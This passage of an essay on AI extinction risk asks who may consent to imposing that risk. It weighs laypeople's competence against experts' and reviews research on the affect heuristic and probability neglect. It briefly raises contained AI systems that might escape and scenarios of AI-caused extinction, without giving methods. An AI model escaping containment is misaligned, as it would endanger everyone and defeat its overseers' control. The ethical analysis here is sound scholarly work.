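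The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is a precedent. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead and the atmosphere didn't ignite, but the physicists hadn't known that for certain beforehand, and they hadn't asked anyone outside the secret project.

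Their case also shows why outsiders might weigh such a risk differently from insiders, even when both have the same report. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose the experts calculate a chance of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a mistake, and if they have, the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times their figure.

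People who are not yet born cannot consent. If the dam lasts 200 years, most of the villagers it endangers have not been born yet, so the city can only ask what they could reasonably accept. Extinction is a stranger case, because the future people it affects would never exist. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that any particular future person has only an infinitesimal chance of existing and so, on a contractualist view, only an infinitesimally weak claim to help. The ex ante view therefore gives little support to anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations is the worst thing about extinction.

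Some philosophers have argued that when we choose for others without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume that they are risk-averse. Some have drawn the odd conclusion that caution on behalf of future people could weaken the case for preventing extinction, because a long human future might go terribly. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, rejects the claim that respect for future people's attitudes requires this kind of caution. Häggström avoids the whole subject, which he has come to see as an impractical detour when the people alive now are in danger themselves.

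The leading AI companies are in the United States, but American voters cannot consent to the risk on behalf of Kenyans or Indonesians, who would die in the same catastrophe and might see less of the profit. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. Such an obligation limits what a government may do to foreigners but doesn't give them a vote.

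### The charge that nobody asked

Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver who, as a bridge starts to lift, asks a passenger and two members of his family whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and they would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked his passengers, while the head of an AI company who releases a powerful model gambles with other people's lives without asking them.

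Russell put the complaint more harshly in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that governments were letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He called this a dereliction of duty, so he was blaming governments as well as the companies, which never sought permission. The odds roughly match some insiders' estimates, since one bullet in six chambers is a 17% chance and Hinton's range is 10% to 20%. Unlike a roulette player, though, AI companies hope to benefit the people they put at risk, for example by curing diseases. That matters a great deal if the risk should be judged by total benefits and harms, but much less if people have a right to refuse it.

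The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

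The two conditions resemble the division of labour in the argument for lay competence, in which scientists judge whether a technology is safe and the public judges whether to have it. Since both conditions must hold, the public could reject superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe. The Statement does not specify how much support counts as strong, or which public must give it.

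The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% may include people with no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence, though it comes from an advocacy group's own poll.

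*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that because general intelligence may not help a species survive in the long run, the question of whether to build artificial general intelligence at all comes before the question of how to make it share human values. It concludes that people who want to build such systems should bear the burden of showing that the risks are manageable, but it does not call for a ban. This is a sensible rule for anyone who imposes a risk on others, but developers could meet it without giving the public any chance to refuse the risk.

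### Refusing also has victims

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful AI launch they would have about 1,400, because everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk of universal death can be as high as about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three. Bostrom also considers models in which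 safety improves with time. In these, it is often better to delay the launch, though usually by less than ten years. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses for himself, but the risk from AI would be imposed on eight billion people, who have different reasons to accept it. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, and people care only about their expected lifespan. A man with five years left should accept any risk of death below 80%, since he stands to go from five years to 25. A student with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25%. At a 50% risk, he should accept and she should refuse, a conflict that the average hides. Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom in 2026, found the argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, so he would decline.

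Bostrom's basic point still holds, because the people who will die without new medicines have not consented to waiting. One answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that law and ordinary moral reasoning give priority to avoiding harm, and traces this to the value of autonomy. On this view, killing people with AI would be worse than failing to cure them with it. But a ban uses the power of the state to stop people who are trying to help, which is more than failing to help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a ban, concedes that it would give up beneficial AI capabilities and create some openings for authoritarian rule. The ban's supporters think racing ahead would be worse.

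Building superintelligence and delaying it both impose harm or risk on people who never agreed to it, but that doesn't entitle a company to choose for everybody. When every option has victims, there is more need for a procedure that gives all of them a voice. Waiting too long is also easier to correct than extinction, because a society that has waited can still change its mind, though too late for the people who died in the meantime. There may also be a middle course. The signatories' organisers want companies to build controllable tools for medicine and other specific problems, which might deliver some of the cures without superintelligence, though nobody can say with much confidence how many.

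### Whose yes is enough

If everyone on Earth had a veto, one person could stop any large project. Häggström concludes from this that informed consent, as doctors practise it, does not carry over to engineering on the scale of a society. Hansson, whom he cites, objects to calling a process "informed consent" if it takes away each person's right to opt out.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a strong social taboo stops highly capable AI systems from acting in ways that affect anyone who has not agreed beforehand. These systems may only make suggestions to humans or act by themselves in contained settings, while narrower systems such as social media algorithms continue as they do now. This strict rule might be workable because it covers only highly capable systems and so does not paralyze other activity. But a contained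 system that might escape already puts everyone at risk, so a strict believer in consent would have to object to building it.

Häggström settles for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed. He thinks neither condition holds now. Even if both did, a majority's support would not be the consent of the people who voted against. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, which he calls his Faust parameter. He may accept that risk for himself, but imposing it on his neighbour needs a further argument, and letting 60% of voters impose it on everyone needs another.

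*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how a group's consent might come from its members' consent. It arrives at a set of options that society could defend, which may contain several options but none that only a few people accept. Suppose 100 citizens say which AI policies they could live with, and 15 accept releasing a system now, 60 accept waiting five years and 45 accept never building it. If an option needs half of them, only waiting has the group's consent. If it needs two-thirds, no option does, and the companies carry on by default. If society waits, the 40 who rejected waiting still have to live with it. A good procedure can give them a reason to accept the result as legitimate, but they still haven't consented to it.

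These arguments concern who may decide. *The Right to AI* (2025) states the democratic version, that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. Its examples are systems that influence loans and university admissions, but the reasoning is at least as strong for a system that might kill people. Like Landemore's case for giving people a say, it doesn't depend on their judging well, so people can be entitled to refuse a risk without having technical knowledge of it.

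Still, the right to decide is less useful to people who cannot understand what they are deciding. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which considers whether an AI system could replace voting, argues that political legitimacy rests on informed consent, and that people cannot commit themselves to something they don't understand. The passengers could refuse because the driver told them what he planned and they knew what a crash was. Before a public vote on superintelligence, someone would have to explain it that clearly, and voters would have to understand the explanation.

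## What competence to make a value judgment requires

A voter who understood such an explanation perfectly would still have to judge whether the risk was worth taking. According to the second premise, that judgment is moral, and technical training gives nobody special authority over it. To test the premise, we need to know what someone must be able to do to make the judgment well.

Doctors have long faced a similar problem. They know far more medicine than their patients but normally need a patient's consent to operate, so they need a way to tell whether the patient is competent to give it. In *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a US presidential commission wrote that this competence requires a reasonably stable set of values and goals, the ability to understand and communicate information, and the ability to reason about the options.

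Judging acceptable risk takes much the same abilities. A commuter deciding about the new speed limit must have relevant values, which here means caring about her time and other people's lives, and be able to apply them to a trade-off. If she says that saving four minutes a day isn't worth two lives, but wants a higher limit on the next road with the same trade-off and can't say what is different about it, she isn't applying her values very well. She must also understand enough about both sides of the trade-off, including that one of the people killed would probably be a cyclist.

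The county's engineer has an advantage over the commuter only in understanding, and she loses much of it once she tells the commuter what she knows. Critics of informed consent doubted that such explanations work. They cited studies in which patients did not know common medical terms or could not repeat what a doctor had told them. The commission replied that people who don't know a term may still be able to learn it, and that the recall studies usually did not establish what the doctor had said. Of the doctors it asked, 48% said that at least nine in ten of their patients could understand most aspects of their treatment, given reasonable time and effort. This figure reflects doctors' opinions rather than a test of patients, and a loss of control over AI is harder to explain than a broken leg.

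The commission also held that capacity depends on the particular decision. A layperson who can't explain how a neural network learns may still be able to judge a given risk from AI if someone describes that risk in terms she can use.

### Whether some people judge moral questions better

The second premise could still fail if some people are better at the moral part of the judgment. Moral expertise, if it exists, is a special, teachable reliability in moral judgment that would give others reason to defer. Many leading British philosophers of the last century denied that they had any. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2015) recalls that C. D. Broad thought moral philosophers had no information about right and wrong that the general public lacked. When an editor invited Broad to write for a volume on philosophy and the public good, focused on nuclear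 weapons, he replied that he had nothing important to contribute and that philosophy probably didn't either.

Singer had attacked this modesty as a young man in *Moral Experts* (1972). He was answering Gilbert Ryle, among others, who argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that caring is enough only in easy cases. To decide whether to tell a wealthy man that he overpaid you or give the extra money to famine relief, you have to gather facts, judge which of them matter, combine them with a moral position and watch for your own bias. Singer thought that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, would reach a well-founded answer more often than someone without these advantages.

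*Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar 2021) defends a similar view by asking people to compare themselves with their future selves. Someone who spends a month reading and arguing about how much to give to charity will trust her judgment more at the end than at the start. If the month has made her more reliable, philosophers are probably more reliable still, because they have spent years on such questions and critics have examined their arguments. Lohmar concedes that his argument does not show that philosophers are as reliable as engineers or doctors.

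Lohmar seems right that preparation helps, but his argument supports laypeople's competence as much as philosophers'. The person who improves over the month is an ordinary person, and Lohmar assumes that most people already do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, whereas they would be helpless on quantum physics. It is less clear how much a philosopher's training adds. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, most said they believe in moral expertise. But they have a stake in the answer, and they disagree about what the expertise consists of.

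### Whether anyone should defer

Even if some people judge moral questions better than others, it doesn't follow that everyone else should adopt their conclusions. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects several popular reasons for doubting moral expertise, including the extreme disagreement among philosophers. His own reason is that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He allows that philosophers may have limited expertise in developing those precepts into a full set of judgments, but he thinks they should not want others to defer to it, because people should run their own lives and govern themselves. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute the argument from common sense.

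Singer's own work suggests why common sense alone can't settle moral questions. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to save a distant child at a similar cost. A philosopher can point out that these beliefs seem to conflict. But Singer accepts that people could resolve the conflict either way, even by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. Similarly, a philosopher might notice that someone accepts a one in a million yearly risk from a reactor but refuses an equal risk from an AI system. That person could change either view, or could find a relevant difference, such as the number of people who would die.

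The philosopher David Enoch offers one of the best cases for deferring to someone else's moral judgment. He describes a man who at first thinks each war his country enters is justified, but within a few weeks always comes to agree with his colleague Alon, who opposed it from the beginning. A new war breaks out, the man again thinks it is justified, and he has the deciding vote on whether to fund it. Enoch thinks he should vote as Alon would.

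Dowding, in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, agrees about the vote but not about the reason for it. In his reading, the man knows that patriotic feeling sways him and not Alon, so he uses Alon to predict what he will think once he has calmed down. He still measures Alon's judgment against his own considered judgment. This reading fits the story well. It also suggests that before deferring to anyone about AI, a layperson would need a record of that person's past judgments that she came to agree with after thinking them over. No AI researcher has such a record on how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

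Expertise in machine learning, the technology behind current AI, is not moral expertise on either Singer's or Archard's account. On Singer's account, it provides some of the information a moral judge needs, but no familiarity with moral argument and no protection against bias. On Archard's account, a machine learning researcher has the same common-sense morality as her neighbours. On Lohmar's argument, some safety researchers' views deserve extra weight because they have spent years thinking about this trade-off, but the views of a nurse who had spent as long reading and arguing about it would deserve the same weight.

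### Experts who know where a value choice leads

People who study risk, law or ethics have a better claim to authority than programmers, because they know what follows from a value choice. Suppose a citizen says that nobody may run more than a one in a million chance of a catastrophe. A risk analyst will ask whether she means per model or per year, which makes a large difference if a company releases many models. A lawyer will tell her that suing for damages can't enforce the rule if no one survives to sue. An ethicist will point out that her rule ignores the lives a system might save. She may not have considered these points, and they might change her mind.

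But the experts can tell her all of these things. Each is a result of adopting the rule, and she can decide whether she accepts that result. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, describes roughly this role for philosophers, who help society make more informed choices while leaving room for people to disagree about how much weight each cost and benefit deserves. Dowding notes that hospital ethics advisers explain options to patients and may help resolve conflicts between families and medical staff, and that government ethics commissions give reasons with their recommendations. But advisers choose which consequences to mention. A citizen who hears only about the lives saved will probably loosen her rule, and one who hears only about the number of models will probably tighten it, so she needs advisers who disagree with one another.

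Handing the decision to the advisers would bring in their own values and interests. The presidential commission observed that doctors who favour one treatment over another are often expressing their own preferences, since biology may not single out a best one. Doctors also misjudged what the public wanted. In the commission's survey, 88% of doctors believed that patients want the doctor to choose the best treatment, while 72% of the public said they would rather decide jointly. Dowding cites evidence that people who say they want to decide for themselves tend to want more direction once they are ill, so the doctors may have been partly right about the patients they saw.

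Shrader-Frechette worries about bias in institutions whose purpose is to promote a technology. She quotes John Kemeny, who chaired the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident and called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a total disaster". Kemeny was talking about how the agency managed risk, but she suggests that the same bias could affect how an institution assesses risk. In AI, the bias might run in either direction. People who build AI systems probably thought them worth building before they took the job, and may own shares in the company. Many safety researchers took up their work because they worried about catastrophe. Neither group is likely to weigh the benefits and dangers as a typical person would.

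Laypeople have interests too. A man with a fatal disease has more to gain from fast AI progress than a healthy student. But these interests differ, so a large and varied sample of citizens won't lean as far in one direction as a profession might. Any sample would still be biased toward people alive now, because it can't include people who are not yet born.

### Reasoning about ends

Some defenders of the public go further and argue that laypeople reason well about what they want, even when they know little about how to get it. The presidential commission gives two medical examples. A patient with a slipped disc chooses surgery over bed rest, although surgery is more dangerous, because earlier long spells in bed left him depressed. A baseball pitcher would rather keep taking cortisone for his elbow than move to another position, although the move would cure the inflammation. Neither man needs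 to know much anatomy, because his choice depends on what he wants from his life, and a surgeon would be wrong to call it a medical error.

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Shrader-Frechette argues that lay aversion to involuntary, catastrophic or unfairly shared risks is often more rational than experts admit. Only 10% to 12% of Americans would choose a home less than a mile from a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste site, and Shrader-Frechette reports that industry spokesmen attribute this to ignorance and paranoia. But a family can understand the risk from a reactor correctly and still turn down a house beside one, because they can find a similar house elsewhere and avoid even a small risk.

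Whether people can make a value judgment depends heavily on how the question is worded. Few people could say whether one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years is an acceptable rate for a nuclear plant. More could say how much lower the rent would have to be for them to raise their children next to it. The second question is less precise, but it lets people use values they have applied before.

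Margolis (1996), in *Dealing with Risk*, is less confident in the public. Judging a risk usually means weighing many complicated costs and benefits, and he points out that laypeople have to do this on matters beyond their normal experience. In one dispute he discusses, over nuclear waste, most experts saw no severe problem given the precautions in place, while the public vehemently disagreed. Margolis was not satisfied with the usual explanation, that experts and the public reason in different but equally sensible ways. He may well be right that unfamiliarity explains some of these disputes. People judging AI risk lack the kind of experience the slipped disc patient had after weeks in bed, because nobody has lived in a world with superintelligent AI.

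### Extinction and very small probabilities

The presidential commission thought that a patient needs enough experience of life to appreciate what each option would be like. Nobody, including the people who study it, has experienced human extinction, so if this kind of appreciation were necessary, nobody would be competent to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes research showing that most people are bad at predicting how they will feel, even about ordinary medical outcomes. It concludes that a test requiring this kind of foresight would risk ruling too many people incompetent.

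In one way, extinction is easier to grasp than a life on dialysis. Most people know what it is to lose someone, and can understand that in an extinction they would lose everyone and die themselves. Its scale is harder to grasp. A person might feel much the same about a disaster that kills one billion people and one that kills eight billion. She may also never have asked herself whether it matters that no one would be born after an extinction. Philosophers have thought about that question far more than most people, but they haven't agreed on an answer.

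Very small probabilities pose a different problem, because most people probably take one in a million and one in 100 million both to mean "almost never". A specialist can work out the expected deaths for a citizen, but can't tell her whether to rely on the result when the chance is tiny and the harm enormous. She might do better to make a comparison, such as saying that AI should endanger her family no more than a nearby dam does, and let an analyst turn that into a number. The analyst would then have to warn her that AI, unlike a dam, might kill everyone.

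Laypeople can probably judge whether a rule should leave room for benefits, and roughly how strict it should be. Few of them could probably choose between limits of one in ten million and one in 100 million for reasons they would still endorse a month later. A rough answer may be enough for now, since the yearly risks that some insiders describe are thousands of times higher than both limits.

### Whether the public wants the job

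Few surveys ask Americans what part the public's values should play in AI policy. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on one, a University of Wisconsin-Madison web survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 and designed to be nationally representative. When respondents divided up future public debate about AI policy, they gave 57% of it to science and 42% to the public's values.

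They also split on whether creating AI is moral. Asked whether it is wrong regardless of its potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed, 26.5% agreed and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. Only 24% agreed that creating AI is "a matter of right and wrong", while 39% disagreed. On the claim that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, 36% agreed and 34% disagreed.

These answers are a little awkward for anyone who says the public should set the limit on AI risk, but they don't bear directly on catastrophe. The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, and the published results include no question about how much risk of disaster people would tolerate. Someone could reasonably think that gambling with human survival is a matter of right and wrong but that recommending a film isn't. The question about debate also didn't cover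 who should decide. A person might want more science in the debate because she feels she lacks facts, and intend to make up her own mind once she has them.

Some respondents may really have wanted scientists to settle the matter. The presidential commission considered patients who leave decisions to their doctors, and distinguished two reasons for doing so. A patient who knows the decision is hers and asks a doctor she trusts to make it is still exercising her right to decide, but one who keeps quiet because she thinks she has no business interfering is not. We can't tell from Eom and colleagues' figures which attitude lies behind the 57%. If it is mostly the second, people may have accepted the idea that acceptable risk is a technical question, contrary to the argument for lay competence.

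Reluctance to judge is poor evidence of inability. Many people who try to get out of jury service turn out to be good jurors. The public also can't avoid value judgments entirely by delegating, because it has to decide whose judgment to trust. Handing the choice to AI companies will probably lead to a different risk limit than handing it to doctors.

### When the public accepts more risk than the specialists

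People who appeal to lay competence in debates about AI mostly want more caution, and polls showing support for a slowdown make the appeal convenient. But the argument doesn't guarantee a cautious answer. Suppose a well-run sample of citizens hears the evidence and accepts a one in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress, while most safety researchers would allow no more than one in 100,000. If technical training gives researchers no special authority when they are less worried than the public, it gives them none here either.

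Medical ethics takes the same approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors used to assume that patients who refused beneficial treatment were incapable of deciding. Clinicians now generally look at how a patient reached a decision, not at what she chose, so a dialysis patient who prefers death to more treatment may be competent. Shrader-Frechette makes this point about a patient who picks the riskier of two procedures for comfort or a quicker recovery.

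A few theorists think some choices are bad enough to count against the competence of the person who makes them. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert discuss a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it has helped her before and nothing else has worked. They would judge her competence partly by what most reasonable people would choose. Critics reply that this lets the majority overrule anyone with unusual values. The critics seem right about everyday choices. But if a citizens' panel accepted a one in two chance of extinction in exchange for slightly better translation software, an observer could reasonably suspect that its deliberations had gone wrong.

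Someone who thinks the public accepts too much risk could also borrow a disputed idea from the same debate. Some ethicists think that a patient needs more competence to refuse a safe, life-saving treatment than to accept it, because a mistaken refusal would kill her. Likewise, the public might need more competence to accept a risk of extinction than to refuse it, because it could later reverse a mistaken refusal. Opponents reply that ability doesn't change with the stakes. A cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is equally skilled whether she is making breakfast or taking a chef school entrance exam.

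Both sides have a point, because higher stakes don't change a person's competence but can justify asking for more evidence of it. Before acting on a panel's decision to accept a high risk, a government could therefore consult a second panel, or allow more time and more opposing witnesses. High stakes would not justify handing the choice to specialists, because they don't make specialists any better at moral judgment either. Bostrom would also deny that wrongly refusing a risk is the less harmful mistake, because he counts the people who die while the world waits.

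A safety researcher who thinks the panel has accepted too much risk can still object. She can show the citizens that they have misread the estimate, or remind them that people abroad would share the danger without having had a say. If her objection is moral, she has to make an argument they can assess, as any other citizen would have to.

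## The affect heuristic and the weighing of AI's benefits against catastrophe

Psychologists have found that people often judge a technology's risks and benefits by a single feeling. People who like a technology tend to think it useful and safe, while those who dislike it tend to think it dangerous and not very useful. A citizens' panel that accepts some risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress has made a trade-off only if its members judged the danger and the progress separately. If people judge AI by a single feeling, a government that asks them how much risk is worth taking may learn only whether they like AI.

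### One feeling, two judgments

Affect, in this research, means the sense that a thing is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) note in *The affect heuristic* that this sense comes rapidly and automatically, as when someone hears the word "treasure", and that a person need not be conscious of it. The affect heuristic is the shortcut of judging a thing's risks and benefits by this feeling. To work out the risks of nuclear power properly, a person would have to recall accident records, think about waste and compare other ways of making electricity. Most people already know whether they like nuclear power and can consult that feeling in a second.

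People who use the affect heuristic will see risk and benefit as opposites, but the two probably tend to rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reason in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that an activity with great benefits may be safe or dangerous, but one with few benefits is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it if it were. Cars kill many people and remain legal because they are so useful, while a toy that killed as many would soon be banned. Yet in several surveys, the more beneficial people thought a hazard was, the less risky they thought it was. They tended to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse.

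Some of those ratings are right. Cigarettes are dangerous and not much use, and vaccines are useful and very safe, so even a well-informed person with no feelings about them would produce a negative correlation between risk and benefit if the list had enough such items. How each person feels about a hazard is more revealing. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite.

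Finucane and colleagues tested another possible explanation. Someone who is asked how risky an operation is might think about the danger, subtract the good the operation will do, and answer "not very". She has reasoned carefully but reported a net figure instead of the risk alone.

### Judging in a hurry

In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk to Australian society and separately for their benefit. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked. Careful subtraction takes time, so hurrying people should weaken the pattern if subtraction caused it and strengthen the pattern if feeling did.

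Time pressure strengthened the tendency to see riskier items as less beneficial. The correlation between different students' risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.37 with a time limit and −0.12 without one. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without. The correlation across items within each student's own ratings averaged −0.45 with the limit and −0.33 without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. This second analysis left out cigarettes and solar power, which had drawn extreme ratings.

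For the argument about lay competence, the −0.12 correlation among the unhurried students may matter more than the −0.37 among the hurried ones. With a correlation that weak, a student's rating of an item's risk barely predicted her rating of its benefit. The unhurried students weren't deliberating at length. They took about 127 seconds over the 23 risk ratings, or five and a half seconds each, barely a second more than the hurried students. That one extra second could make so much difference is a little odd. Time pressure may have worked mainly by flustering people, which Finucane and colleagues had expected to be part of its effect. The figures for single items are also shaky, because each group had only about 27 students.

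### Hearing only one side

In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon (219 elsewhere in the paper) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student read only one kind of passage, arguing for high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk passage about nuclear power mentioned its good safety record, the federal regulators at every plant and the fact that the Three Mile Island accident had harmed nobody's health. It gave no information about benefits.

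After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about the benefits. Students who read only about high benefits, such as a supply of electricity that did not depend on oil imports, likewise lowered their ratings of risk for all three technologies.

The effect was less uniform than the averages suggest. A passage changed the rating it was meant to change in half of the 657 trials. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts, while in 31% it stayed the same and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Both ratings therefore changed as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all trials. Many students evidently took in a fact about safety without changing their minds about usefulness.

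In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with the original passages and 1,552 adults, half in the United States and half in Britain.

| What people read | Prediction for the other rating | Average change, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
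| Benefits are low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The prediction failed only in the last row. People who read that a technology was of little use rated it as less useful, but not as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may stir stronger feelings than information about benefit, and that people may be sensitive to the fact that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. If the second suggestion is right, laypeople were using some sound knowledge alongside their feelings.

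The replication is strong evidence that information about a technology's risks changes judgments of its benefits, and vice versa. But as Efendic and colleagues point out, neither experiment showed that feeling caused the changes. Some people may take "beneficial" to mean "good" and "risky" to mean "bad". If they learn that reactors are safe, they have good reason to call them more beneficial, because a safer reactor is a better one. The changes were also modest, about one point out of ten or less.

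Even modest changes could matter in the public argument over AI if they carry over from electricity and food. A company that publicised its medical discoveries would then make AI seem safer without making it safer, and a campaign about extinction would make people doubt the discoveries.

### When feeling drowns out the probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that strong feelings can also make people ignore how likely a harm is, which he called probability neglect. When people vividly imagine a terrible outcome, they think about how bad it would be and hardly consider its chances.

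A year earlier, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. When the loss was $20, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, roughly the expected loss in each case. When the loss was replaced by a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so a probability 99 times as high raised the price by less than half. Pleasant prospects had a similar effect. Most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money.

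Probability neglect is a serious problem for anyone who wants laypeople to help set a risk threshold, because a threshold for catastrophe is likely to be a very small number. Suppose researchers ask one group whether they would accept an AI system with a one in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, and ask another group about a chance of one in 100 million. The first risk is 1,000 times the second. If the thought of extinction determines the answers, both groups will refuse equally firmly. If extinction stays abstract, both groups may treat the risk as zero and accept it. In either case, a regulator could not tell from the answers where between the two numbers to set the limit.

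The problem may also arise with larger probabilities, since 1% and 99% are ordinary figures. Someone horrified by the idea of extinction might react the same way to Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%, so even a fairly large improvement in safety might not change her answer.

Still, a person who gives the same answer at every probability has not necessarily neglected probability. She may believe that no company is entitled to gamble with everyone's life without their consent, however small the chance of disaster. Someone too frightened to think about the odds would give the same answers. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking about other risks that people impose on her without her consent, such as the risk from a neighbour's car. If she accepts some of those because the chance of harm is small, she does care about probability and needs a reason for ignoring it with AI. Her reason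 might be that a car, unlike AI, could not kill everyone.

### How Germans rated AI

The best evidence here on whether people see AI's risks and benefits as opposites comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,100 adults recruited to match the German population. Each person saw 15 statements, randomly chosen from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. The list ranged from everyday matters to speculative ones, such as AI perceiving humans as a threat. People rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

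On scales from −100 to +100, the average score was 35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for the overall evaluation. People tended to see the riskier developments as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 between risk and usefulness across the 71 statements. Those who saw more risk in AI also generally saw less use in it, with a correlation of −0.64 across the 1,100 people.

Brauner and colleagues found that usefulness predicted the overall evaluation better than risk did. Their regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the other stays the same, gave usefulness a weight of 0.67 and risk a weight of −0.49. Together, the two accounted for about 96% of the differences in evaluation between statements. The preprint's abstract gives weights of 0.71 and −0.50. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports the same conclusion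 from the 2025 journal version.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the affect heuristic than they look, because many of the statements described outcomes that were clearly good or bad. For example, one said that AI "improves our health" and another that it "is misused by criminals". A person only needs to understand these statements to rate the first useful and the second risky and useless. Some ratings also did not fit the pattern. Respondents thought it fairly safe for AI to create valuable works of art, but considered this one of the least useful developments on the list.

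The correlation across people is harder to dismiss, but it does not show how anyone reached a rating. Someone who has concluded that companies exaggerate what AI can do and release it carelessly will rate it low on usefulness and high on risk, and both beliefs may be true. Another result more strongly suggests a single feeling behind the ratings. Brauner and colleagues also asked how harmful each development would be to society, but dropped the question because the answers had a correlation of 0.93 with those about personal risk. A retired teacher might well think that AI in warfare would greatly harm society without putting her in much danger, but respondents seem mostly not to have made such distinctions.

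In this survey, how likely people thought a development was had almost no relationship with how they evaluated it. This does not show probability neglect, because the question was whether the development would be good or bad. A person can answer that without considering how likely it is, just as she can say that a house fire would be terrible without knowing how often houses burn down.

### Whether an answer based on feeling is a trade-off

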